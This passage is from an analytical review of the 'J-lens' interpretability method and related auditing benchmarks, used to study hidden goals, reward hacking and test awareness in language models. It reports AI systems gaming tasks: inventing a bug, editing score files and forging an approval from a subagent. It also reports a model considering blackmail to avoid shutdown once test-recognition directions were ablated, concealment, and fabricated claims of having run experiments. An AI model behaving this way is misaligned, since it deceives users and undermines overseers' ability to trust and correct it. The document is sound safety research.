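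It's also unclear what the words mean. They appeared on every kind of prompt, including simple arithmetic, as a constant trace of narrow training would. Gurnee and colleagues interpret them as a persistent representation of the hidden goal, alongside the model's representation of itself. But part of the training used documents describing the supposed biases, so the words may instead reflect those documents. A comparison model trained on the same documents, but not to exploit the biases, would help show whether the words come from the goal or the documents.

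Auditors had other ways to find this objective besides a lens. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found it in the original auditing exercise, using a variety of tools. Black-box auditors could also request dozens of recipes and notice the chocolate, although they would have to think of recipes first. The J-lens signal has the advantage of appearing on prompts where the model behaves completely normally.

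### Deception words before any cheating was rewarded

The second organism came from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions saved during its training, giving each the same 40 ordinary coding prompts. In half of the prompts, the user asked for a function for their own system, and the other half included a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in the top ten of the J-lens readout.

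| Version | Training up to that point | Deception words when the reply starts with "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Fine-tuning on invented documents that describe ways to cheat at coding tasks | Many |
| After coding practice | Also reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the model learned to cheat | The most |
| After safety training | Also reinforcement learning from human feedback | Fewer, but still present |

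On a request for code that checks credit card numbers, the baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The readouts of the other three versions contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a representation of deceptive intent at the moment the model commits to responding.

The second row makes that interpretation doubtful. The words were already common before any reinforcement learning, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating but never rewarded for it. That training may have taught it to associate coding with fraud. The words also appeared when the user wanted code for their own system, with no test to cheat. An auditor who saw "fraud" in such a readout and concluded that the code was fraudulent could easily be wrong.

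Other evidence suggests that exposure to the documents alone does not explain the count. The count rose during coding practice, when the model was learning from its own attempts rather than from more documents about cheating. It fell with safety training, which also improved the model's behaviour but did not fully correct it. Training on documents can also change what a model does. Every model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained on documents about a behaviour then showed that behaviour more than the original model did. The version trained only on documents may therefore have acquired some tendency to cheat along with the vocabulary.

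The J-lens showed no such words on prompts unrelated to coding. Both explanations predict this result, because the model's misconduct is limited to coding and the documents were also about coding.

Three experiments could tell them apart:

- **Change the documents.** Train another version on documents that describe the same cheating but attribute it to a different model. If the words appear just as often, exposure is enough to explain them.
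- **Compare replies within one version.** If the words reflect intent, they should be more common before replies that cheat than before replies that don't, even when the prompt is the same.
- **Remove the words.** Ablate their directions and count how often the model cheats. A drop would suggest that the cheating depends on them, with the usual checks for damage to the model.

Without such evidence, the readings are still useful as a reason to investigate the model's coding behaviour. Safety training had made the model look well behaved in chat-like tests, but an auditor who saw the J-lens readout would at least know to test its coding. An easier way to do that is to run the model's code on inputs that the visible tests don't cover and see whether it works.

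### Giving the readouts to an auditing agent

Reading grids by hand is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an agent could use the J-lens without human help. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 six transcripts and 18 claims about what the audited model had been thinking. The agent could ask for the top 25 J-lens words at any position, from one layer about 71% of the way through the audited model. Another model scored each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the quality of its evidence.

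In one transcript, a faulty calculator returned 492 where the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the calculator's error. In another, the model repeatedly worked out that an answer was 24 but kept writing 48. The researchers ran the same agent with SAE features and with natural-language autoencoders, which turn a state into a written description.

The J-lens agent did about as well as the agent with written descriptions on four of the six transcripts and clearly worse on the other two. In one of those two, a model that could earn a reward for even numbers answered 42 when the user asked for an odd number. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called suggestive but inconclusive. It scored 4.5, while the agent with written descriptions scored 10.0. A written description can show how the ideas are related, which a list of words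 often can't do.

On the other transcript, the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. One claim was that the model had inferred the user was a Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-related words at the positions before that word, so the agent rejected the claim and lost points.

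That answer may have been right. The researchers took the correct answers from an earlier study that used the written descriptions, so the J-lens was marked wrong whenever the two methods disagreed. They acknowledge that the descriptions may be unreliable. They also didn't test an agent that read the transcripts without any tool. The transcripts contain a lot of evidence, such as the model's long struggle over 24 and 48, so we can't tell how many points the J-lens added. Finally, the researchers gave the agent the claims, so it didn't have to do the harder task of working out what to look for.

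### A larger test of auditing tools

Sheshadri and colleagues included those missing pieces in February 2026. They trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and others from 40,000 documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using conversations rewritten to remove the confessions. For half of the models, they also penalised the original confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

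The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each audit, it could chat with the model and use one extra tool, but it received no hint about the behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool, or 896 per tool.

The lens tool applied the logit lens at layer 50 to 50 general questions about the model. To shorten the output, it kept only positions where the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction had a KL divergence above 12. The researchers chose this threshold because it gave the most informative readouts on 12 of the models. Filtering this way is a sensible method of looking for information that is missing from the model's output, but gibberish also differs greatly from the final prediction, so the filter may have kept a lot of noise.

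With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of audits. Neither the logit lens nor SAEs helped much on any type of model. The best tools were black-box methods in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the replies. Success rose to 58.0% when the audited model continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% when its replies were prefilled. Much of this gain came from the helper. When the agent had to write its own inputs for these methods, success was only 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with chat alone.

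The lens may have done so much better on the taboo models because the task was easier. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to expect and read the states at positions suited to that kind of secret. The secret was also a single word, which is what a lens produces. A tendency to become more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on doesn't correspond to any one token, and 50 general questions may never cause the model to represent it.

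Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at why useful evidence often failed to help the agent. One reason is that evidence is easier to find than to interpret. For example, one model cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE tool showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

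Extra information could also distract the agent. With summaries of conversations from Petri, another automated auditing tool, it identified the hidden behaviour in 41 of 64 audits of a model that gives in to users who are wrong, up from 17 with chat alone. But it recognised a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, down from 60, because it spent its time on ideas from the summaries. A noisy readout could have the same effect, as the words from the untuned model did in the taboo word test.

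White-box tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits, and SAE features about regulation and government raised the number to 8. A tool that describes states in words raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. White-box tools generally helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising success on these from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse than chat alone.

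At first, some of these organisms would finish a reply and then invent the user's next message. The researchers found this in about 20% of the 11,060 audit transcripts they checked. An auditor could easily have mistaken this flaw for the hidden behaviour. It came from a mistake in the training data for the stronger method, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

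AuditBench appeared five months before the J-lens, so it doesn't show whether a better lens would help an agent more. The J-lens found "reward" and "bias" where the logit lens found nothing, but an agent would still have to notice those words and work out what to test. The J-lens would also have to compete with black-box tools that succeed in more than 80% of audits on models trained on documents.

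The models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession were the hardest to audit. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best represents how hard future production models will be to audit.

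## Reading unspoken judgements during safety tests

With a production model, unlike a model organism, auditors have no known answer to check their findings against. If the model behaves well on a safety test, its developer can't be sure that it would behave the same way elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to six cases from Anthropic's audits of Claude models. They compared the readout with the transcript in all six, and in one, a blackmail test, they also changed the model's internal state and measured the effect on its behaviour.

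### The blackmail test

In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to email. It learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. According to Anthropic's short research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), earlier Claude models sometimes responded with blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never does.

The researchers took readings at selected positions in the prompt, before the model had written anything:

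| Point in the prompt | Words in the J-lens readout |
|---|---|
| Early on | "fake", "fictional" |
| The emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (the start of "blackmail"), "compromise", "scandal" |
| The end of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| The shutdown announcement | "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "self", "preservation" |
| A timestamp showing that the shutdown is near | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
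| Just before the reply | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this sequence as the model noticing an opportunity for blackmail, seeing the shutdown as a threat to its existence, and considering coercion. But most of the words fit the emails as well as they fit a plan. Anyone reading about a secret affair might think of scandal and leverage, and the scenario makes blackmail a fairly obvious possibility. The appearance of a word for an act is also poor evidence that the model intends the act, since "murder" and "assassination" appeared just before the reply, yet the model never attempted even blackmail in 180 unaltered runs.

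An auditor could narrow down what "survival" and "preservation" mean here by running a matched prompt in which the executive plans to shut down some other program instead of the assistant. If the words still appeared, they would probably reflect the story in the emails and not the model's concern for itself.

When the test is repeated, the model processes the prompt in the same way each time, and the runs differ only once it starts choosing words for its reply. Thirty runs therefore give thirty replies but only one set of readings for the emails in the prompt, so a reading of "fake" there can't explain why one run ends differently from another.

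### Removing the signs of recognition

The researchers tested whether recognising the scenario as artificial affected the model's behaviour by removing that recognition as far as they could. They used the 28 tokens described earlier, including "fake", "fictional", "dummy", "mock" and "sham", which they had picked from the readouts of six versions of the scenario as unambiguous signs that the model saw it as artificial. They ablated these tokens' directions in the middle layers at every position, and ran each version 30 times with and without the ablation.

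| Outcome | Unaltered model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The unaltered model typically began its reasoning by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics", then declined to act. After ablation, it treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. In most ablated runs it still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

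The increase is unlikely to be a coincidence. If ablation made no difference, the chance that all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated half of the runs would be about 1 in 10,000. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model held back partly because it recognised the test. This is reasonable, although the ablation may also have affected behaviour in other ways.

Nanda's concern is that the ablation may just have stopped the model from writing "this is a test", so that it never reached the refusal that usually follows. Two details suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The ablated tokens included "testing" but not "test", so the researchers hadn't directly removed the most obvious word, though the two words' directions probably overlap. Also, about 52 of the unaltered runs never mentioned a test, and the model attempted blackmail in none of them. If not mentioning a test were enough to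 raise the blackmail rate to 7%, we would expect about four attempts in those runs. Either the model had silently recognised the test in those runs, or the ablation changed something besides what the model wrote. The numbers are small, though, and runs of the same prompt may resemble each other.

Another possibility is that the ablated directions represent more than tests. "Fake", "sham" and "fals" (a fragment of words like "false") also relate to dishonesty. Removing their directions might make a model less alert to wrongdoing, whether or not it thinks the situation is real. To check, researchers could ablate the directions for words about deceit that have nothing to do with testing. The usual control, ablating unrelated directions, would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

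"Fictional" is ambiguous in a different way, because it can also accompany role-play unrelated to a safety test. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of the model's turns, but not when the system prompt identified the model as Claude.

The 7% figure is also weak evidence of how often Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail in a real office. The researchers measured it on an altered model reading artificial emails, whereas the deployed model would have all its directions intact and different evidence about whether its situation was real. The ablation may have partly created the harmful tendency that Gurnee and colleagues say it exposed, and which they describe as "otherwise entirely concealed". Zero attempts in 180 runs is also compatible with a true rate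 of up to about 1.7% in the unaltered model. Making the emails more realistic would be a good complementary test because it leaves the model unchanged.

The transcripts alone show that the model often recognised the test, since it wrote this in 71% of runs. The lens added evidence of recognition before the reply began. It also gave the researchers the directions to remove, which they needed for this experiment.

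### The fabricated search results

In the second case, another AI agent was auditing Claude Opus 4.5 and invited it to search for anything it was curious about. Opus chose recent research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. The auditor returned invented search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus didn't mention any of this and instead told the user about progress in interpretability that it had made up.

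The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) explains that the user couldn't see the search results. According to the post, Anthropic's system card (the safety report it publishes with a model) called the incident the "most concerning single example of deception-related behavior" the company had observed during training. The obvious suspicion is that the model was hiding bad news about its maker.

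The J-lens reading suggests another explanation. At a position inside the search results, the top words included "fake", "injection", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it had correctly identified them as a prompt injection.

"Injection" is the most informative of these words. A model reading about a corporate scandal might well represent "fraud", but it has little reason to represent "injection" unless it suspects the text itself. The transcript didn't reveal this suspicion, so the readout added useful information. However, Gurnee and colleagues report no ablation or swap for this case, so they haven't shown that the suspicion caused the omission. A model could distrust the results and also avoid repeating bad news about Anthropic. Giving it equally suspicious results containing good news about the company would help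 separate the two motives.

Even if the researchers' account is right, recognising a prompt injection excuses only the omission. It doesn't explain why the model invented research progress when it could have told the user that the search results looked false.

When the user asked whether Opus had seen the results, the lens showed "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure" at the question mark. The researchers read this as a turn toward candour. But the user had just questioned the model's honesty, which could produce these words regardless of what the model was about to do.

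### Four cases from the Opus 4.6 audit

The remaining four transcripts come from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Gurnee and colleagues say the lens shows words related to deception or rule-breaking in each transcript, even where the nearby text doesn't obviously suggest them.

| Case | What happens in the transcript | What the lens shows | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
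| Invented bug | Asked to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, the model fails. It decides to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. | "panic" at the comma where it changes course; "fake" on the word "add" and while it wavers between fabricating and trying again | An emotional reaction, followed by deceptive intent |
| Edited scores | Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edits the score file instead of the system. | "manipulation" as it types the false values; "realistic" in the sentence where it decides to make the edit | Probably an intention to make the false data look plausible |
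| Silent override | A tool returns a wrong value. The model uses the correct one without disclosing the change. | "hiding" before the tool has responded; "secret" just after the wrong value | "Hiding" reflects a system prompt that presents tool calls as private; "secret" is a sign of concealment |
| Self-issued approval | The model has a subagent, a helper that it directs, approve its action. It then uses the approval as if it came from a person. | "fake" and "fraud" as it writes the message; "unsafe" as it acts | Awareness that the approval is false and the action improper |

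In the first case, the lens showed "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception, so it wasn't just repeating the model's own text. But the transcript shows the plan soon afterwards, so a reviewer would catch the fabrication without a lens. "Panic" is less convincing because programmers call a serious operating-system crash a "kernel panic", and in a session about kernel bugs the word may have nothing to do with an emotional reaction. A simple check would be to read the same position in a session where the model finds a real kernel bug.

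The edited scores raise a similar problem. "Manipulation" can mean deception, but "data manipulation" is also an ordinary term for processing data. According to the research paper, "realistic" is "likely" a sign that the model was trying to make the numbers look plausible. Anthropic keeps that qualification in its summary but also writes that the lens "reveals [the model's] intentions". A model asked to fill a file with sample data might produce both words because its task is to write plausible numbers, not because it intends to deceive.

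The silent override is the weakest of the four examples. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned the wrong value, when the model had nothing to conceal. The researchers reasonably attribute it to the system prompt's description of tool calls as private, which could also explain why "secret" appeared a moment later. Running the same system prompt with a tool that returns the right value would be a useful comparison.

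The readout may be most useful in the case of the self-issued approval. The transcript shows that the approval didn't come from a person, but it may not show whether the model knew this mattered. A confused model might sincerely believe that a subagent can authorise its actions. The words "fraud" and "unsafe" in the readout are evidence that it knew better. The difference could affect how a developer responds, since clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would do less about a model that knowingly breaks the rules.

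These cases also show how much an interpretation depends on context. The lens gives the word "fake" each time, but the researchers take it to mean that the situation is artificial in the blackmail test, that someone else's text is false in the case of the search results, and that the model is fabricating something in two of the Opus 4.6 cases. All of these interpretations are plausible, but a model that forges an approval during an audit might represent "fake" because of the forgery, because it suspects an audit, or both.

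It's hard to tell how representative the six cases are, because the researchers don't report how many similar transcripts there were in which the lens showed nothing useful. They also knew what the model had done before they interpreted the words, and someone who already knows about an invented bug will find "panic" more meaningful than someone who doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the lens "often" makes silent reasoning visible in the cases they examined. A blind test would be more informative. Reviewers could try to tell misbehaving sessions from ordinary ones using only the lens readouts.

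### Over-reading a vivid word

In an experiment on controlling thoughts, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but the J-lens showed both "bridge" and "damn".

The model may be catching itself thinking about the bridge and swearing. Anthropic encourages this reading in its summary, writing that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails", and the fuller experiment gives it some support. The researchers told the model either to think or not to think about each of 40 concepts (30 famous names and 10 common nouns), and ran the same prompts on the base model. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a word reached the top five at any point in the copied sentence.

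| Instruction and model | Words beginning with "fail" | "damn" |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't think about it", trained assistant | 93% | 82% |
| "Don't think about it", base model | 17% | 30% |
| "Think about it", either model | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters because some words in a readout can come from flaws in the lens. In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some text positions add a lot of noise to the average used to build the J-lens. Their J++-lens also filters out spurious words. If "damn" were only noise of this kind, we would expect to see it under both instructions.

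The experiment therefore links "damn" to the instruction not to think about something, but not to failure to follow that instruction, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They call their interpretation, that the model is assessing its own thinking, "more speculative" than their other findings on self-monitoring. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes to compare with the failures. Text about trying not to think of something often describes people failing, so the model may have learned to associate the instruction with failure. The base model's 30% suggests that some of this association exists before assistant training.

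Some of the team's other prompts partly suppressed the forbidden concept, so researchers could compare successes with failures on those prompts. If "damn" appeared equally often in both, it would be a response to the instruction. If it appeared mainly after the concept did, that would make it more credible that the model notices its lapse.

An experiment on the model's preferences had more informative controls. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. They then wrote the opening of its reply so that it picked the option it had rejected. Right after that opening, the J-lens showed "BUT". This signal was much stronger than in the base model, and much stronger than when the researchers made the model choose its preferred option, state a wrong fact, or attribute an implausible preference to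 someone else.

In 88% of cases, the model then argued for the option it had rejected. The transcript showed no sign of disagreement, so the readout contained information that the text didn't. The controls also make it unlikely that "BUT" is a general reaction to errors, because "false" and "despite" also appeared after factual mistakes, while "BUT" was specific to the model's own preferences. The controls don't show that the model felt reluctance or that the signal affected what it wrote next.

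### What system cards and outside audits used

When Anthropic examined internal states as part of its assessments of new models in the second half of 2026, it relied on natural-language autoencoders rather than lenses. It used them in the model-internals sections of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September.

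*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains two models together. The first is a language model that describes each internal state, and the second tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the state accurately but doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so the descriptions need checking just as lens readouts do. Anthropic had already used the method in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6.

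For both system cards, an investigator based on Claude read transcripts alongside these descriptions. It looked for places where the model's internal state seemed to conflict with its stated reasoning or to contain more than its behaviour revealed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

In one Opus 5 transcript, the model was checking expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although there was nothing about grading in the prompt. The model then gave the double-counted total in its final report without mentioning the overlap. The transcript alone shows that the model didn't do what it had written it would do, and the description suggests why. A list of words containing "grader" and "lenient" would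 have been harder to interpret.

The Mythos 5.1 card has an example closer to the invented bug. The model rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one version had won "decisively" in its test runs. It could not run code in that session, so a careful reader could tell that the claim was false. The descriptions also included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests that the model knew the claim was false.

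Anthropic gave these findings limited weight. The investigator mostly examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and the internal states came from early versions of the models, not the released ones. The card for Mythos 5.1 lists cases in which the model's internal states, but not its output, represented an environment as fake and the model took an unauthorised action anyway. In other cases, its internal states represented its actions as breaking rules. Anthropic writes that similar issues had appeared in earlier models and that it doesn't consider any of them "indicators of significant misalignment concerns".

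The company did raise its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low in the July card to low in the September card. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests, not to anything found in their internal states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, keeps the rating at low and refers to the company's August risk report for the reasoning. In the release announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the main evidence for the model's good behaviour is an automated audit of what it does in thousands of simulated situations.

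Internal evidence was more prominent in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. According to its summary of the alignment tests, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and interpretability analyses indicated that it knew these actions were out of bounds. These analyses helped characterise behaviour that the tests had already found.

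Outside evaluators had less opportunity to use a lens. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, gave Opus 5.5 five tasks before its release, over ten business days of API access. This access lets a tester send prompts and receive replies but not read internal states. METR was studying the model's effect on AI research and said it did not assess the model's alignment.

The July system card includes results from alignment tests of Opus 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one test, the model continued an effort to undermine safety research in only 2 of 1,482 samples. But the institute warned that models can tell its tests from real use when asked, and that some evidence suggests they can act on this recognition without mentioning it. It therefore couldn't be confident that Opus 5 would behave as well in deployment. An ablation like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could show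 whether unspoken recognition affected the result.

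## What a lens can miss

Most of the findings so far began with a word that appeared in a readout. Auditors also have to decide what to conclude when no worrying word appears, and that depends on how often the lens would have shown one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden plan. If the lens reveals a fraction $d$ of such plans, and we ignore false alarms, the chance of a plan after an empty reading is

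$$P(\text{plan}\mid\text{no word}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}$$

If the lens reveals 90% of plans, an empty reading lowers the chance of a plan from 10% to about 1%. If it reveals 50%, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if it reveals 20%, to about 8%. Nobody knows this share, $d$, for production models, but several reasons suggest it is well below 100%.

### Concepts without a token of their own

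A lens can directly show only ideas that have their own token in the model's vocabulary. *Blackmail* shows up as "black", and the idea of a prompt injection shows up in the J-lens as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to recognise as belonging together. An abstract idea may be spread over so many tokens that none of them ranks highly, even if the model represents the idea along a single direction.

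*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures this loss on 126 multi-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens found single-token concepts well, but its success fell sharply as the concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's separate tokens didn't help. Coordinate swaps also worked much less often on longer concepts.

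The template lens, mentioned earlier for its habit of skipping to the answer, was the researchers' first remedy. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the audited model's states at the ends of these passages to get $\mu_w$, and then calculated a direction for the word:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot.

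With directions for about 12,700 common words, the template lens did roughly as well on four-token concepts as on single-token ones. It also made new swaps possible, such as replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven", which changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens directions for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this result.

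The template lens was less reliable than the J-lens at the final layer, where its top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time. A few irrelevant words also kept appearing near the top, so the researchers deleted them from the vocabulary, and the lens can no longer show them even when they are relevant. The lens needs a few hundred forward passes for each word, so covering the whole vocabulary takes millions. Because someone has to choose the words in advance, the lens still can't show a phrase that nobody thought of.

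The oracle lens generates its own phrases, so it doesn't need a list. Gurnee and colleagues first trained a model to convert any phrase into an approximate template direction. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose directions together reconstruct as much of a state as possible. In the blackmail test, the J-lens gave "black", while the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing". On a piece of faulty code, the oracle lens gave "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug.

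After the researchers rescaled the states to even out their most variable directions, the oracle's phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average. The method also requires fine-tuning two extra models. Both depend on template directions, so they may inherit the template lens's errors. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the method with nine prompts, which can't show how often the phrases are wrong.

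### Words without a sentence

Even if every concept had its own token, a readout would not show how the concepts are related. A readout of "deceive", "user" and "tool" could mean that the model plans to deceive the user, that the user is trying to deceive the model, or that a tool has misled them both. The model may well represent the difference, but a list of words can't show it.

This makes a worrying word in the readout harder to interpret, and it also means that a worrying plan may not produce any. Suppose a model plans to send a customer's file to a competitor. The readout might contain "file", "customer", "email" and "competitor", all of which could appear in an ordinary sales task. A keyword search for "fraud" or "secret" would find nothing unless the model also represented the plan as wrong.

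Phrases from the oracle lens help, but they may still leave out the important part. "Blackmail him by revealing" gives the act, the victim and the method, but not who would blackmail him.

### How much of the state the words cover

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much of a state its J-lens words account for by finding the combination of a few word directions that came closest to the state. They added directions until another one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, this typically happened at about 25 words. Those words accounted for at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions could explain.

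Variance is a poor measure of importance, since the small part of a concept's vector inside the J-lens directions had most of the effect on what the model reported. Much of what lies outside those directions also seems unlikely to interest an auditor. When the researchers compared SAE features with the J-lens directions, at most about 15% of the features pointed clearly toward a few words without simply predicting the next token. The features that didn't point toward any words mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a countdown or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

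But the lens also misses some information that ordinary words can describe. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that each read one chosen property from a model's state, and removed the part of each probe that overlapped with the J-lens directions. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, which shows that the model's state encoded the tense, yet the word "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking.

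The opposite also happened when the researchers showed the model JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. In the J-lens, "python" rose by several standard deviations, but the probe for real Python code barely moved. The same pattern held for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 examples of each. The J-lens seems to show the labels a model is currently using, which can differ from what the model has registered about the text.

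### What survives as numbers but not as words

A lens gives every token a score, and the scores contain nearly all the information in the state. GPT-2's 50,257 scores depend only on the 1,600 numbers in the normalised state, so anyone with all the scores could normally recover that state. Most of the loss happens when an auditor looks at only the few highest-scoring tokens.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives in smaller sets of scores. They showed three open models pictures and asked for a one-word answer on whether each picture contained a particular object. Some pictures were computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes, and others were photographs. They then trained probes to recover facts about the picture from the full state, tuned-lens scores, or the model's final scores.

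The table gives the linear-probe results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The question sometimes mentioned the object's colour, but it was never about the other shapes or, in the photographs used for the last column, about people.

| What the probe received | Colour of the object (accuracy) | Number of other shapes (average error) | Whether the photograph contains a person (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
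| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| An equal number of the highest final scores | 0.85 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Final scores for "yes" and "no" only | 0.14 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The final scores for "yes" and "no" contained almost no information about these properties, but the tuned lens's scores for the same two words across the layers contained a good deal of information about the scene. A small neural network did even better with these scores, detecting a person with 90% accuracy. Someone reading the scores would see only "yes" and "no" becoming more or less likely, and would have no reason to infer that the scene contained a person.

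A prediction trajectory also loses information. Even when Fedzechkina and colleagues included every version of "yes" and "no", such as "Yes" and "NO", the linear probe's average error in counting the other shapes was 0.74 from the trajectory, compared with 0.60 from the full state. These probes show that a simple classifier can recover a fact that is missing from a readable list, but not that the model used that fact in its answer.

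### Tasks that run without the words

The information the lens misses would matter less if models needed the words it shows in order to act. Gurnee and colleagues ran several experiments to find out which tasks depend on J-lens words.

In the swap experiment described earlier, "Spanish" appeared in the readout, but replacing it with "French" didn't stop the model from continuing the passage in Spanish. The researchers also inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked the model whether the language changed partway through. The model still answered "Yes" after the swap, although the swap should have made the surrounding text look French too.

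In a second experiment, the model used information that never appeared as a word. The researchers asked it to continue passages whose lines were all about the same length. To break its own lines in the right place, the model had to track the number of characters in each line. In one example, no number appeared among the J-lens's top words anywhere in the prompt. The earlier swap of counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break either.

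When the researchers asked the model how long a line in the same passage was, number words appeared at twenty positions. The model answered "46", and the swap changed this to "65". The results were similar across eleven passages. The model had the count in both cases, but the count appeared in the readout only when the task required the model to report it or calculate with it.

A lens can show some steps of a task and miss others. When Sonnet 4.5 worked on the earlier sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed "doubled" as well as the intermediate results, and swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is correct for tripling. But swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-lens directions. The researchers also mapped how the parts of the state influenced the answer, and most of the influence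 came from parts with no word attached.

For a broader test, they returned to the ablation of the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position and measured its effect on fourteen tasks:

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Essentially none, even when the ablation covered the most layers | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
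| Performance fell well below that of the smaller, unaltered Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, multi-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
| A much smaller drop when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly | Mathematics word problems, tested both ways |

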